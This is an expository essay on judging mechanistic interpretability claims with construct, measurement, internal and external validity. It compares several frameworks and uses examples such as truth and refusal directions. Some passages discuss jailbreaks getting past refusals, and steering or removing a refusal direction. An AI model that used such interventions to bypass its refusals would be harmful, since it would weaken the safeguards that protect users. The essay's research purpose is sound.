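# Judging evidence about the inside of neural networks: construct, measurement, internal and external validity

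## What validity means and how a network's internals are studied

A language model turns a text into lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers that multiply, add and compare them, and turns the last list into a prediction of the next word. Training sets the weights that govern this arithmetic. No engineer writes down the resulting procedure, so researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to recover it from the numbers. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the field by the explanations it produces, which must be about the model itself, describe causes and be open to refutation. Such work usually ends in a mechanistic claim, a statement that a named part of the network represents something or carries out a computation.

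Psychologists and social scientists have made claims about unseen causes for much longer. They can't directly observe intelligence, or how a pupil would have done at a different school. They use "validity" to mean how well the evidence supports such a conclusion. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, define it as the approximate truth of an inference and treat it as a matter of degree. Since 2025, several frameworks have applied this vocabulary to neural networks, where claims can fail in many of the same ways.

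A researcher might claim that a direction in a model's activations represents truth. Activations are the numbers that the network computes between its input and its output. At each layer they form a vector, which is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The researcher feeds the model a collection of statements, half of them true, and finds a line through that space along which the true ones mostly lie toward one end. If the collection was small, the finding may be luck. A second run with a different random seed may yield a different line. The line may sort the statements by something that correlates with truth in this collection, such as how often similar sentences appear on the internet. The network may contain the information but not use it when it answers. The result may hold for short statements about cities but not in a long conversation or in another model. Even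 if the result has none of these problems, the researcher may claim more than the data support by concluding that the model "knows when it is lying".

Shadish and colleagues introduce validity with the case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to solve arithmetic problems, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst concluded that the horse was responding to subtle cues from the questioners about when to start and stop tapping. The answers were correct, but people were wrong to infer from them that the horse was doing arithmetic.

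### The methods and what each one yields

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer updates an activation vector for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Researchers did much of the early work on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. If *h* is the activation vector at one layer and one token, a direction is a vector *v* with the same number of entries, and the product *v · h* gives the activation's position along that direction.

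A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from *h*. The commonest kind computes

*p* = σ(*w · h* + *b*),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the researcher fits *w* and *b* to labelled examples. The yield is a score for every new input and an accuracy on examples held back from the fitting. The vector *w* is one candidate for the "truth direction". High accuracy shows that the information is there to read, but the later layers of the network may never read it.

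A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a short sum,

*h* ≈ *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …,

where *c* is a constant vector and the *d*'s are learned directions, often many thousands of them. Training pushes nearly all the coefficients *f* to zero on any given input. This yields a dictionary of features and a record of which inputs activate each one. A person or another language model then reads those inputs and gives the feature a name, such as "false statements". Training supplies the direction; the name is an interpretation.

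Unlike probes and sparse autoencoders, ablation changes the network's computation. The researcher removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another input, and measures how far task performance falls.

Activation patching works with a pair of inputs. Suppose the first is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a competent model completes with "Mary". In the second, Mary does the giving, and the completion should be "John". The researcher stores an activation from the first run, inserts it at the same place in the second run and watches how far the output moves toward that of the first. If *m* is the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", a common score is

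(*m*<sub>patched</sub> − *m*<sub>second</sub>) / (*m*<sub>first</sub> − *m*<sub>second</sub>),

which is 0 when the patch changes nothing and 1 when it brings back the first output in full. Patching therefore yields an estimate of how much of the difference between two outputs passes through one place in the network.

In steering, the researcher replaces *h* with *h* + α*v* while the model runs. This changes the text the model produces, and the researcher can track the change as the strength α increases.

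A circuit is a subset of components and connections that a researcher claims produces a given behaviour. The best-known example comes from indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. In 2022 Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, part of an online framework for judging such claims, these heads detect the duplicated name, suppress it and copy the remaining name to the output. Researchers who study a circuit produce a diagram and usually a faithfulness score, which is the share of the full network's performance that remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit.

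A probe is much like a psychological test, since both turn something hidden into a score, while ablation, patching and steering are experiments. Caamaño-Alegre and Caamaño-Alegre recount in *From Ontological Traits to Validity Challenges in Social Science* how social scientists developed separate traditions of thinking about validity for tests and for experiments. A claim about a truth direction often needs both traditions, because a researcher may find the direction with a probe and then steer with it.

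### The test tradition: what a score means

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), explained the committee's four kinds of validation in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Predictive and concurrent validity both rest on a criterion, an independent measure that the tester wants to predict. The criterion is measured later than the test in a predictive study and at about the same time in a concurrent one. For example, an employer who doesn't care whether applicants can manipulate blocks may still find that block scores predict something the employer does care about. Content validity requires the test items to represent a defined universe of tasks. Construct validity is needed when the tester wants to say what quality lies behind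 the scores and no criterion or universe of content is adequate to define it. Cronbach and Meehl call this postulated quality a construct.

Their worked example is an imaginary test X. Scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology examination. That correlation is enough to show that X predicts sweating, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might equally measure academic aspiration. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add more results. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with the loss of intellectual efficiency under painful electric shocks and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Average scores are highest for patients with anxiety states, followed by those with reactive depression, people classed as normal and, lastly, psychopathic personalities.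 Correlations with social class, vocational aim and value orientation are negligible, which makes academic aspiration an unlikely explanation. The whole pattern supports the anxiety interpretation, provided that the current theory of anxiety explains the correlations the studies found and predicts none where they found none.

The same step separates two interpretations of a truth probe. If a researcher only wants to sort true statements from false ones, the labels are the criterion, and accuracy on new statements is the right evidence. But a researcher who claims that the model represents truth has postulated an attribute of the model, and there is no criterion to check that attribute against. Accuracy is then like the 0.50 in the example, a result that the claim explains but that rival claims may explain as well.

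People can also come to trust a measure more than the criterion first used to check it. They first trusted the mercury thermometer because its readings agreed with how hot things felt. They later trusted it over their own sense of heat because its readings were more regular and the kinetic theory explained them. Cronbach and Meehl regard this bootstrapping as legitimate. A probe could in principle likewise become more trusted than the human labels it is based on, though it would need comparable support from sources other than those labels.

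Later test theorists came to treat all validity as construct validity. Messick (1987) argued in *Validity*, a report that became an influential handbook chapter in 1989, that construct validity is the only type and that it calls for many lines of evidence. Messick also wanted testers to justify the use of a test as well as its interpretation, and to include the consequences of testing in that justification. Three American associations for education, psychology and measurement now publish joint standards that tie validity to the interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Shepard (2016) considers this consensus real progress after a century of disagreement. The textbook chapter *Validity in Psychological Tests* concludes that it makes little sense to certify a test itself as valid, because the test can have strong support for one interpretation or population and weak support for another.

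### The experimental tradition: what a study shows about causes

The psychologist Donald Campbell came to study validity through experiments in education and social science. By his later account, students in the 1950s had come to believe that randomly assigning people to groups removed every threat to a study's conclusions. In a 1957 article, he therefore distinguished internal validity, which concerns whether the treatment made a difference in the specific instance studied, from external validity, which concerns the populations, settings and variables to which the effect generalises.

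Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, kept the distinction between internal and external validity and judged 16 study designs against 12 common threats, such as outside events that coincide with the treatment and dropout rates that differ between groups. They called internal validity the basic minimum, without which nobody can interpret an experiment, and noted that features which help one kind of validity may harm the other. Work on networks has the same tension. Patching is cleanest when two prompts differ in a single name, but such prompts are a poor sample of what people type.

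Cook and Campbell (1979) added statistical conclusion validity and construct validity to the two existing types, internal and external validity. They took the term "construct validity" from Cronbach and Meehl. According to Shadish and colleagues, they separated construct validity from external validity mostly for practical reasons, since the list of threats had grown so long that readers needed help remembering it.

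The two traditions agree that validity is a property of conclusions, not methods. Test theorists apply it to an interpretation of scores, and Shadish and colleagues apply it to an inference. A randomised trial can still mislead if people drop out of one group faster than the other, or if the sample is too small to detect the effect. Similarly, we can't call activation patching itself valid or invalid, but we can judge whether a particular patching experiment supports a particular conclusion well.

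### The four types, with a postcard and a network

In *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025) write a causal claim as "α causes β in γ", where γ stands for the conditions. They point out that each of the claim's four parts can be wrong. In their invented example, a laboratory gets a court in Riverside County, California, to mail postcards to people with a jury summons. Half of the recipients get an ordinary reminder. The other half get a postcard saying that failure to appear could result in fines or imprisonment, and their turnout is 10% higher. The laboratory announces that enforcement messages cause juror turnout. A claim of the same form about a network might be that adding the truth direction causes honest answers in chat models.

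Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the presumed cause and effect vary together, and how strongly. If the laboratory had mailed only 20 cards of each kind, its 10% would have been one or two people, too few to base a policy on. A researcher who steers a model on 20 questions and sees the number of honest answers rise by two has equally weak evidence.

Internal validity concerns whether the covariation, once established, is causal. The threatening cards may have gone disproportionately to people who would have turned up anyway, though random assignment makes this unlikely. In a network, the researcher sets the treatment directly, which rules out that kind of self-selection but not other explanations. For example, setting a head's output to zero may give later layers a value that never occurs in normal operation. If performance falls because of that disturbance, the researcher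 may credit the head with a role in the task that it does not have.

A study has a problem with construct validity when it finds a real causal effect but mislabels the cause or the outcome. The enforcement card had a longer text than the reminder, so the effect may have come from the length. The outcome may be mislabelled too, if the court counted excused absences as turnout. Shadish and colleagues describe a real case in which many studies found that jail sentences did not reduce repeat offences among drunk drivers compared with milder penalties such as fines. Researchers then began to ask whether offenders experience jail as the more severe punishment. The finding of no effect stood, but it may not have been a finding about severity. In GPT-2 Small, anyone can compute and display the attention pattern of head 9.9 on sentences like the one about Mary and John. But the label "name-mover head"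 is a theoretical term, as Mechanistic Validity observes, and it carries assumptions about the head's role that the pattern alone does not support.

External validity is whether a causal relationship holds for other people, settings, treatments and outcome measures. The invented laboratory repeats its trial in Orange County, which is richer, and finds no effect. Similarly, Mechanistic Validity rates the 26-head circuit's external validity as weak, and weakest in the reach of the interventions and the transfer to other architectures.

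Researchers have long disputed whether internal validity should be its own category. The test theorist Lee Cronbach argued in 1982 that it is trivial, because saying that something made a difference on one occasion tells us nothing unless we also say what it was. Shadish and colleagues reply that scientists have often established a causal relationship years before they agreed on what to call the cause. In the Hawthorne factory study, for example, researchers first attributed changes in workers' output to lighting and later to the presence of observers. Internal validity also requires different reasoning from construct validity, since ruling out rival causes is a different task from matching an operation to a concept. Esterling and colleagues accept the distinction but deny that internal validity has priority. A randomised trial supports the claim "enforcement messages cause juror turnout"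 only with assumptions about what the messages were and where the result applies, and social scientists seldom state those assumptions.

For networks, both sides are partly right. The finding that ablating head 9.9 lowers the score on a set of prompts is worth knowing even if "name-mover" is the wrong description of the head, and later researchers can build on it. But the claims readers remember, and that a developer might act on, nearly always include a label like "name-mover".

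### Two terms with more than one meaning

The scope of "construct validity" changed when the term moved from tests to experiments. Cronbach and Meehl applied it to the quality underlying a test score. Cook and Campbell applied it mainly to causes and effects, and left people and settings largely to external validity. In their 2002 book, Shadish and colleagues assign all labelling to construct validity and all variation in the causal relationship to external validity, so construct validity also covers how participants are described. For example, psychologists have called people with low intelligence-test scores "retarded" when the cause may have been a language barrier. The findings of an experiment on such a group would be attributed to the wrong population, even if the treatment and outcome were correctly labelled.

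A truth direction raises the question in each of these senses. In the test sense, the question is whether the probe's scores reflect truth or something else, such as how familiar a sentence is. In a steering experiment, the treatment, the outcome and the set of prompts all need correct labels. Adding the direction might make the model more confident in general, the grader might mark as honest whatever agrees with common opinion, and the researcher might call the prompts "factual questions" when all of them concern geography. A third usage has appeared in the literature on networks. Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* includes under construct validity whether the claimed entity is a coherent theoretical concept, judged by criteria that include falsifiability and minimality. A concept can meet these criteria and still be the wrong name for a given result.

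"Measurement validity" is even more confusing, because two literatures use it for nearly opposite things. In *Measurement Validity*, written for political scientists, Adcock and Collier use it to mean that observations capture the ideas contained in a concept. For a ranking of countries by democracy, this means that the scores reflect what the scholar means by democracy, which a psychologist would call construct validity. *Mechanistic Validity* uses the term for the trustworthiness of the instrument, meaning that its readings are repeatable, calibrated and distinguishable from a baseline. One of its examples is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps between two inputs after which the network's output matches the prediction of a proposed algorithm. A score of 0.48 is only slightly better than the 0.44 that random vectors reach.

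From here on, construct validity has the 2002 book's broad sense of how well the evidence supports reading a result as being about the thing named. The name may be given to a probe's score, a component, an outcome or a set of prompts. Measurement validity has the narrow sense used in the work on networks, which is whether an instrument's numbers are repeatable, have a stated unit and clearly differ from baselines. Mechanistic Validity adds interpretive validity to these older types, which is whether the verbal account of a mechanism stays within what the evidence supports. Under these definitions, a truth probe could do well on measurement validity, giving the same scores from every random seed and far outperforming a probe on a network with random weights, while tracking only how familiar a sentence is.

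## Which framework to use

Machine learning researchers used validity terms to judge tests of what a system does before applying them to its internals. Jacobs and Wallach argued in 2021 that people who measure algorithmic fairness should borrow from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures what nobody can observe directly. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) extended the argument to bias in language models. It discusses a popular measure, the Word Embedding Association Test, which compares how close a word's vector lies to the vectors of pleasant and unpleasant words. The results shift with how often the words occur in the training text, and two lists of words with similar meanings sometimes give contradictory answers. The test also seems to predict bias poorly in the tasks for which people use the vectors, so a researcher can compute a bias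 score without knowing what it measures.

The 2025 review *Measuring what Matters* covers benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare language models. Its 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. They found weaknesses in the phenomena measured, the tasks and the scoring metrics that undermine the conclusions people draw from the scores, and they made eight recommendations for designing better benchmarks.

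The move to studying internals was gradual, since the word-vector test was already a test of a model's internals. But a benchmark score usually supports a claim about a whole model, such as that it is robust. A mechanistic claim is that component *C* carries out computation *T* in model *M*, and researchers need experiments as well as scores to support it. They can also describe the same ablation in different ways, either as a fact about a single attention head or as the discovery of an algorithm.

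### The Mechanistic Validity framework

Mechanistic Validity is the most detailed attempt to cover all these questions. The specification pages on its website are dated 16 May 2026 and list no author, so readers have to judge the framework on its content alone. Some of its reference figures are the project's own estimates.

The framework organises existing methods of measurement under 27 criteria and five types of validity, without adding new methods. Each type of validity draws its criteria from a different discipline.

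The construct validity criteria in *Mechanistic Validity* draw on the philosophy of science. Suppose a researcher claims to have found the circuit for indirect object identification. To meet the falsifiability criterion, the researcher should first state what result would refute the claim, naming a metric, a threshold and a dataset, such as faithfulness below 0.50 on paraphrased prompts. Structural plausibility means that the weights fit the claimed role, so a head that supposedly copies names should have weights that copy. Task specificity means that the circuit does better on its own task than on a related one, such as subject-verb agreement. Minimality means that removing any single component lowers faithfulness by a meaningful amount, by default 2 percentage points. Convergent validity means that two unlike methods find much the same circuit. Both methods should find at least half of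 the components that either one finds.

Measurement validity comes from measurement theory and has six criteria, all about the instrument. Mechanistic Validity requires scores to be stable across samples of prompts, random seeds and training checkpoints (reliability) and comparable across model sizes (invariance). Scores should exceed those for random vectors by more than 0.10 (baseline separation). The instrument should detect known circuits without many false alarms (sensitivity), and the researcher should compare its scores with published values (calibration). The last criterion, construct coverage, is included because a flexible instrument can produce a high score whatever the network contains.

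The criteria for internal validity are modelled on neuroscience, where researchers destroy or stimulate tissue to learn what a region does. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Internal Validity*, a component is necessary if ablating it removes more than 10% of performance, while ablating a random set of the same size removes less than 5%. It is sufficient if the network keeps at least 70% of its performance when researchers ablate everything else. Ablation should also damage the target behaviour more than a related one (specificity). The result should recur on at least two of three tests: new prompts, new random seeds and other training checkpoints (consistency). Two ablation methods should agree, which makes it less likely that side effects of one method explain the result (confound control).

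Mechanistic Validity takes its criteria for external validity from pharmacology. The intervention should change the component it was aimed at (intervention reach), and the effect should grow with the strength of the intervention (graded response). The effect should be much larger on the target task than on others (selectivity) and large enough in absolute terms to support the proposed explanation (effect magnitude). The result should hold when prompts are paraphrased and appear in another model of the same family (robustness). The mechanism should also be found in a different model family, using a rule for what counts as a match that was fixed beforehand (cross-architecture generalisation).

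Interpretive validity is the type that originated in work on neural networks, though it relies on three levels of description that David Marr proposed in 1982 for the study of vision. A computational claim is about the problem a mechanism solves, an algorithmic claim is about the procedure it uses, and an implementational claim is about the weights or activations that carry out the procedure. "Head 9.9 is a name-mover" could be a claim at any of these levels. Mechanistic Validity's *Interpretive Validity* requires the researcher to state the level (level declaration) and have evidence suited to it (level-evidence match). Ablation and inspecting the weights can support an implementational claim. For an algorithmic claim, the researcher also has to swap activations between inputs and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The different kinds of evidence should fit one account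 (narrative coherence). The researcher should test at least one rival circuit and one rival interpretation (alternative exclusion), and should claim no more than the weakest evidence allows (scope honesty).

Mechanistic Validity's *Dependency Order* arranges the types of validity in a chain: construct, measurement, internal, external, interpretive. A vague construct leaves nothing definite to measure, and an unreliable instrument makes any causal evidence that depends on it unreliable too. A researcher needs a sound local result before asking how far it extends, and can judge the wording of a conclusion only after gathering the rest of the evidence. Work on a later type may begin before an earlier one is finished, but success at a later stage doesn't make up for an earlier gap. For the same reason, the framework has no overall score. An average would hide the fact that two circuits with equal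 faithfulness may have quite different weaknesses.

### Problems with the design

The criteria don't fit the order. Falsifiability is the only one of construct validity's five criteria that a researcher can meet before measuring anything, although construct validity is supposed to presuppose nothing. The other four require an analysis of weights, faithfulness scores, ablations or a second discovery method. The website is also inconsistent about the order. Mechanistic Validity's *Reading This Site* puts measurement after internal and external validity, and *How to Audit a Claim* starts with level declaration, which belongs to the validity type that should come last.

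The "construct first" rule conflicts more deeply with Cronbach and Meehl's view that testing refines the construct, much as the thermometer came to correct felt heat. Van der Wal and colleagues take a similar view of bias. They point out that psychologists have made progress on intelligence without agreeing on a definition, and argue that an approximate shared notion is enough to start with if researchers are explicit about their assumptions. But the rule does prevent researchers from defining "the indirect-object circuit" as whatever a discovery method returns, in which case no result could count against the claim. The two positions are compatible if the researcher fixes the definition for one study, revises it in light of the results, and tests the revised claim on new data.

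Mechanistic Validity takes its criteria for external validity from pharmacology, which is odd because the concept is Campbell's and the paper credits Cook and Campbell with it. Most of these criteria describe the effect in the setting where the researcher first found it, not how far it generalises. Someone who studied one model with one sentence template could satisfy four of the six (reach, graded response, selectivity and effect magnitude) without testing the behaviour on a new template or in a second model. Graded response arguably belongs under external validity, since Shadish and colleagues count variation in the treatment as part of it. The other three fit better with the causal experiment itself. All four are still useful checks. For example, a researcher who ablates a head only at full strength can't tell a specific mechanism from general damage.

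The framework's five types of validity leave out statistical conclusion validity. It presents construct, internal, external and measurement validity as the four traditional types, but Cook and Campbell's list had statistical conclusion validity in place of measurement validity. Some of the framework's criteria do include statistics. Under the reliability criterion, for example, the 95% confidence interval should be no more than 0.10 wide, because a faithfulness score of 0.87 from 50 prompts may have a margin of 0.15 either way. But none of the 27 criteria requires researchers to count how many components, layers and metrics they tried before reporting one. If none of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads mattered and a researcher tested each at the usual 5% level, about seven would pass by chance. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* makes statistics central.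 It requires researchers to register a prediction before they generate the test data, check it blind on held-out models, and report effect sizes for their interventions.

Task specificity is a criterion under three types of validity, each with a different threshold. Under construct validity, the circuit's faithfulness on its own task must exceed its faithfulness on a related task. Under internal validity, the loss from ablation on the target task divided by the loss on a related task must exceed 1. Under external validity, a similar ratio must exceed 3, at the lowest intervention strength that has a clear effect. Suppose a model is equally good at two tasks, and disabling a circuit at any strength reduces performance twice as much on the target task as on the other. The ratio of 2 passes the internal test but fails the external one. A ratio of 5 would pass both, so a reader who counts how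 many types of validity have support would count one finding twice. Mechanistic Validity's *How to Choose an Instrument* sets a fourth threshold, a ratio of at least 2, for scores from activation swaps.

These numbers are proposals. The framework's pharmacology page gives the scale drug developers use, on which a selectivity below 10 is not selective and one above 100 is acceptable. Mechanistic Validity calls these cut-offs "conventions, not laws", and the same caution applies to the framework's own thresholds. Its external validity page recommends at least five intervention strengths, while *Criterion E2 — Graded Response* sets the minimum at seven. A researcher can reasonably use 0.70 as a default for sufficiency, but a circuit that keeps 69% of performance is in practice no worse than one that keeps 71%.

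### The alternatives

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) proposes five principles but sets no thresholds for meeting them. A preliminary principle, numbered zero, is that every inference depends on how the researcher measured. The first of the five is to treat the unit of explanation, whether neuron, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis. In the brain's prefrontal cortex, for instance, researchers can still decode task variables from a population of neurons after excluding every neuron that is individually selective. The second is to distinguish information that is present in a network from information that the network uses.

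The third distinguishes showing that a component matters from showing what it does. When researchers suddenly silence one song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers after a while. The sudden silencing disrupted downstream circuits, so the immediate breakdown was a poor guide to the region's own function. The example also counts against Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens*, which treats the deficits that follow brain lesions as permanent and bases its contrast with network ablation on that assumption.

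The fourth principle concerns how the parts depend on one another. Mice keep a planned movement in mind through activity in both hemispheres of a motor area. When researchers briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity pattern quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the pattern had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. This suggests that each hemisphere can hold the plan and restore it in the other, which researchers could not have learned by silencing only one. The fifth principle is to look for what stays the same across random seeds, tasks and models, and then to reconsider the original unit. Two sparse autoencoders may learn different individual features that span the same region of activation space, in which case the region is the better unit. Hu and colleagues set no fixed order, and a study may use only some of the principles. This suits exploratory work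 better than "construct first" does, but it gives readers no rule for deciding when a claim has enough support.

Rival explanations are the concern of Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*. They begin with a case in which two teams produced seemingly valid accounts of the same model on the same algorithmic task, and the accounts contradicted each other. To choose between such accounts, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, from four schools in the philosophy of science. The Bayesian virtues include accuracy and the ability to explain many observations together. From Thomas Kuhn come consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness, which is success on data that nobody had when the explanation was made. The nomological school values appeals to general laws. From Karl Popper and David Deutsch come falsifiability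 and being hard to vary. An explanation *E* is hard to vary if no small edit to it would raise

log(accuracy of *E*) − complexity of *E*.

An explanation that someone can patch after every failed prediction, at little cost in complexity, does badly on this measure.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi then rate four methods. They find circuit analysis strong on falsifiability but weak on unification, because researchers mostly study circuits one at a time and seldom connect them or derive general laws. They rate compact proofs higher. In this method, a researcher uses an explanation of a model to prove a minimum level for its accuracy. A better explanation gives a tighter guarantee from a shorter proof, though when they wrote, nobody knew how to get useful guarantees for much larger models. The virtues help most in comparing two accounts, but a simple, unifying account can still be false of the network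 being studied.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, also lists five dimensions for evaluating methods: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. Attribution faithfulness is the match between the importance a method assigns to a component and the effect of intervening on it. Completeness includes coverage, the share of prompts on which the components have a meaningful effect. Stability is robustness to things that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed or a paraphrase, and causal validity combines necessity, sufficiency and specificity. Researchers can measure human interpretability by how much better people predict the model's behaviour with the explanation than without it, a test that none of the other frameworks has. But no dimension covers whether a component's name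 is correct. The survey includes a measure of agreement between people who interpret the same explanation, but they could all agree on the wrong label. Barez and colleagues also concede that their metrics are not the only reasonable ones and that thresholds may lack a theoretical basis.

Three narrower proposals each deal with one step. Joshi and colleagues (2026) want researchers to define the estimand, the exact causal quantity an experiment is meant to estimate. Lin and Liu (2026) want papers to disclose the assumptions under which the evidence identifies a causal claim. The "Dead Salmons" paper treats an explanation as a statistical surrogate, a simpler model to test against null models.

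| Framework | What the researcher supplies | What it catches that the others tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic Validity | Evidence on 27 criteria under five types | An algorithmic claim that rests on ablation alone |
| Joshi and colleagues | A definition of the causal quantity | An experiment that answers a different causal question from the one in the claim |
| Lin and Liu | A list of assumptions and what follows if they fail | A high score that supports the causal claim only under unstated assumptions |
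| "Dead Salmons" paper | A statistical comparison with null models | An explanation that the method would also produce where no mechanism exists |
| Hu and colleagues | Evidence on five questions, in any order | The wrong unit of explanation, or parts with no account of how they work together |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | A comparison of rival explanations by their virtues | An explanation that someone can adjust to fit any result |
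| Barez and colleagues | Scores on five dimensions | Prompts that the components don't account for, and explanations that don't help people predict the model |

The five types of Mechanistic Validity are the best starting point for judging a finished claim, because each type of failure has its own remedy: a clearer definition, a baseline, another intervention, a new model or a more modest description. But statistical conclusion validity should again be a separate type, and external validity should have Campbell's meaning, with dose and selectivity treated as part of the causal experiment. A single specificity result should also count only once. The narrower proposals add detail at particular steps, such as null models for the instrument and a list of assumptions for the causal claim. Hu and colleagues are more helpful to a researcher who is starting a project and doesn't yet know whether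 to look for a neuron, a direction or a circuit.

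## State the claim and define what it names

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a chat model's activations and claims, "This is the refusal direction." Refusal here means that the model declines a request, such as one for help building a weapon. A reader can't tell from the claim whether the researcher used the direction to predict refusals or to cause them, or what result would show the claim to be false.

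### Three claims about refusal

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use refusal as an example to distinguish claims of different strength. They follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which has three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual.

The association claim is that a researcher can decode refusal from the activations at a certain layer. The researcher runs the model on many prompts and records the activation *h* at that layer, along with *y*, which is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it complied. The claim is true if knowing *h* improves the prediction of *y*, so that *p*(*y* | *h*) ≠ *p*(*y*). It can be true even if the model neither represents refusal at this layer nor decides there whether to refuse. For example, an earlier layer might detect violent vocabulary and affect both *h* and the refusal by separate routes.

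The intervention claim is that changing the activation changes refusal. The researcher replaces *h* with a chosen value *h̃*, lets the rest of the network run, and compares the new refusal rate, *p*(*y* | do(*h* := *h̃*)), with the usual one. A difference shows that changing *h* affects refusal under the tested conditions. Other parts of the network may also be able to produce refusals, and the effect may disappear on new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals.

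The counterfactual claim concerns a single prompt. After a jailbreak has made the model give a harmful answer, the researcher claims that a particular change to the activation would have made the model refuse. Even if this is true, the same change might not work on other prompts.

Joshi and colleagues argue that patching and ablation rarely establish counterfactual claims, because Pearl's procedure also requires a model of what stays fixed when the activation changes. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds for a neural network, because someone who has the weights and fixes the random seed can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. Counterfactual claims that name a concept are still hard to establish. For example, "If the model had recognised the request as harmful, it would have refused" could refer to many different changes in the activations, and some may lead to refusal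 while others don't.

Researchers often choose words that suggest a higher rung than their method supports. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, compare the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. It found a gap between wording and method in 53.5% of the claims it could score. Typically, a paper reported a patching result with a word like "encodes" or called its finding "the circuit". The study's codebook treats both as counterfactual language, though many researchers write "encodes" when they mean only that a probe can read the property. Excluding the cases that depend entirely on such conventions lowers the figure to 47%. The pilot is better evidence of ambiguous wording than of wrong results. A researcher with only a probe can easily avoid the ambiguity by writing "is decodable from".

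### The quantity, the interventions and the rivals

Besides choosing a rung, the researcher has to choose the estimand, the exact quantity to estimate. If *v* is the proposed refusal direction, the estimand might be the average change in the refusal rate on harmless requests when the researcher adds 8*v* to the activations at layer 14. An estimator is a procedure that approximates this quantity, such as averaging the change over 500 requests. A probe's accuracy approximates a different estimand, so even perfect accuracy would leave the size of this effect unknown.

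The class of interventions is the set of manipulations that the claim covers. Adding *v* is one manipulation, and removing the part of *h* that lies along *v* is another. A model might refuse everything when the researcher adds *v* but still refuse harmful requests when the researcher removes *v*, because the model has a second route to refusal. Then *v* is sufficient to cause refusal but not necessary for it, although the name "the refusal direction" suggests that it is both.

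An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that the available evidence can't distinguish. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet does. Similarly, if every request that the model refused mentions a crime, *v* may stand for refusal or for crime. Adding historians' questions about crimes that the model answers would separate the two hypotheses.

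How small the class has to be depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that knowing the representation up to stretching, rotating and shifting is enough to sort prompts into two groups, since a straight boundary will still separate the groups. Steering may require knowing only the subspace a concept occupies. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires knowing the individual elements. Narrowing the class to one answer usually takes assumptions as well as data.

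### The web of relations behind a name

A researcher can estimate a well-defined quantity and still give it the wrong name. Cronbach and Meehl thought a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of lawful relations that connect it to other constructs and to observable things. Their example, test X, had a small network linking anxiety to sweating, shocks and psychiatric diagnoses.

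Induction heads, a good example from language models, are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. Mechanistic Validity lists four relations that researchers can test separately. The heads have a characteristic attention pattern, they depend on a head in an earlier layer that tracks the previous token, they help the model continue repeated sequences, and their appearance during training coincides with an abrupt change in the loss curve. A "circuit" supported only by the data that led a researcher to propose it has no such set of relations, and its name only redescribes those data.

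Consider the claim "the model represents that a statement is false". It is about what the model treats as false, which may differ from what is false. Suppose a researcher has a direction along which false statements tend to score high. A small nomological network for the claim might look like this:

| Related to | Prediction | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Scores are high for statements the model rejects when asked, including true ones it rejects by mistake | The direction follows something in the text that correlates with the researcher's labels |
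| Negation | Inserting "not" raises the score of a statement the model accepts and lowers the score of one it rejects | The direction detects negative wording |
| Rare wording | Unusual phrasing has little effect on the score | The direction measures familiarity |
| Instructed lying | When a prompt tells the model to assert something it normally rejects, the score stays high | The direction predicts the coming answer |
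| Reasoning | Raising the score of a premise makes the model rely on it less | The information is present but the model doesn't use it |

The predictions about answers and lying depend on each other. The model's answers are a good guide to what it treats as false only when it has no reason to mislead. The lying test shows whether the direction still works when the answers are unreliable, so it matters most to a developer who wants a lie detector.

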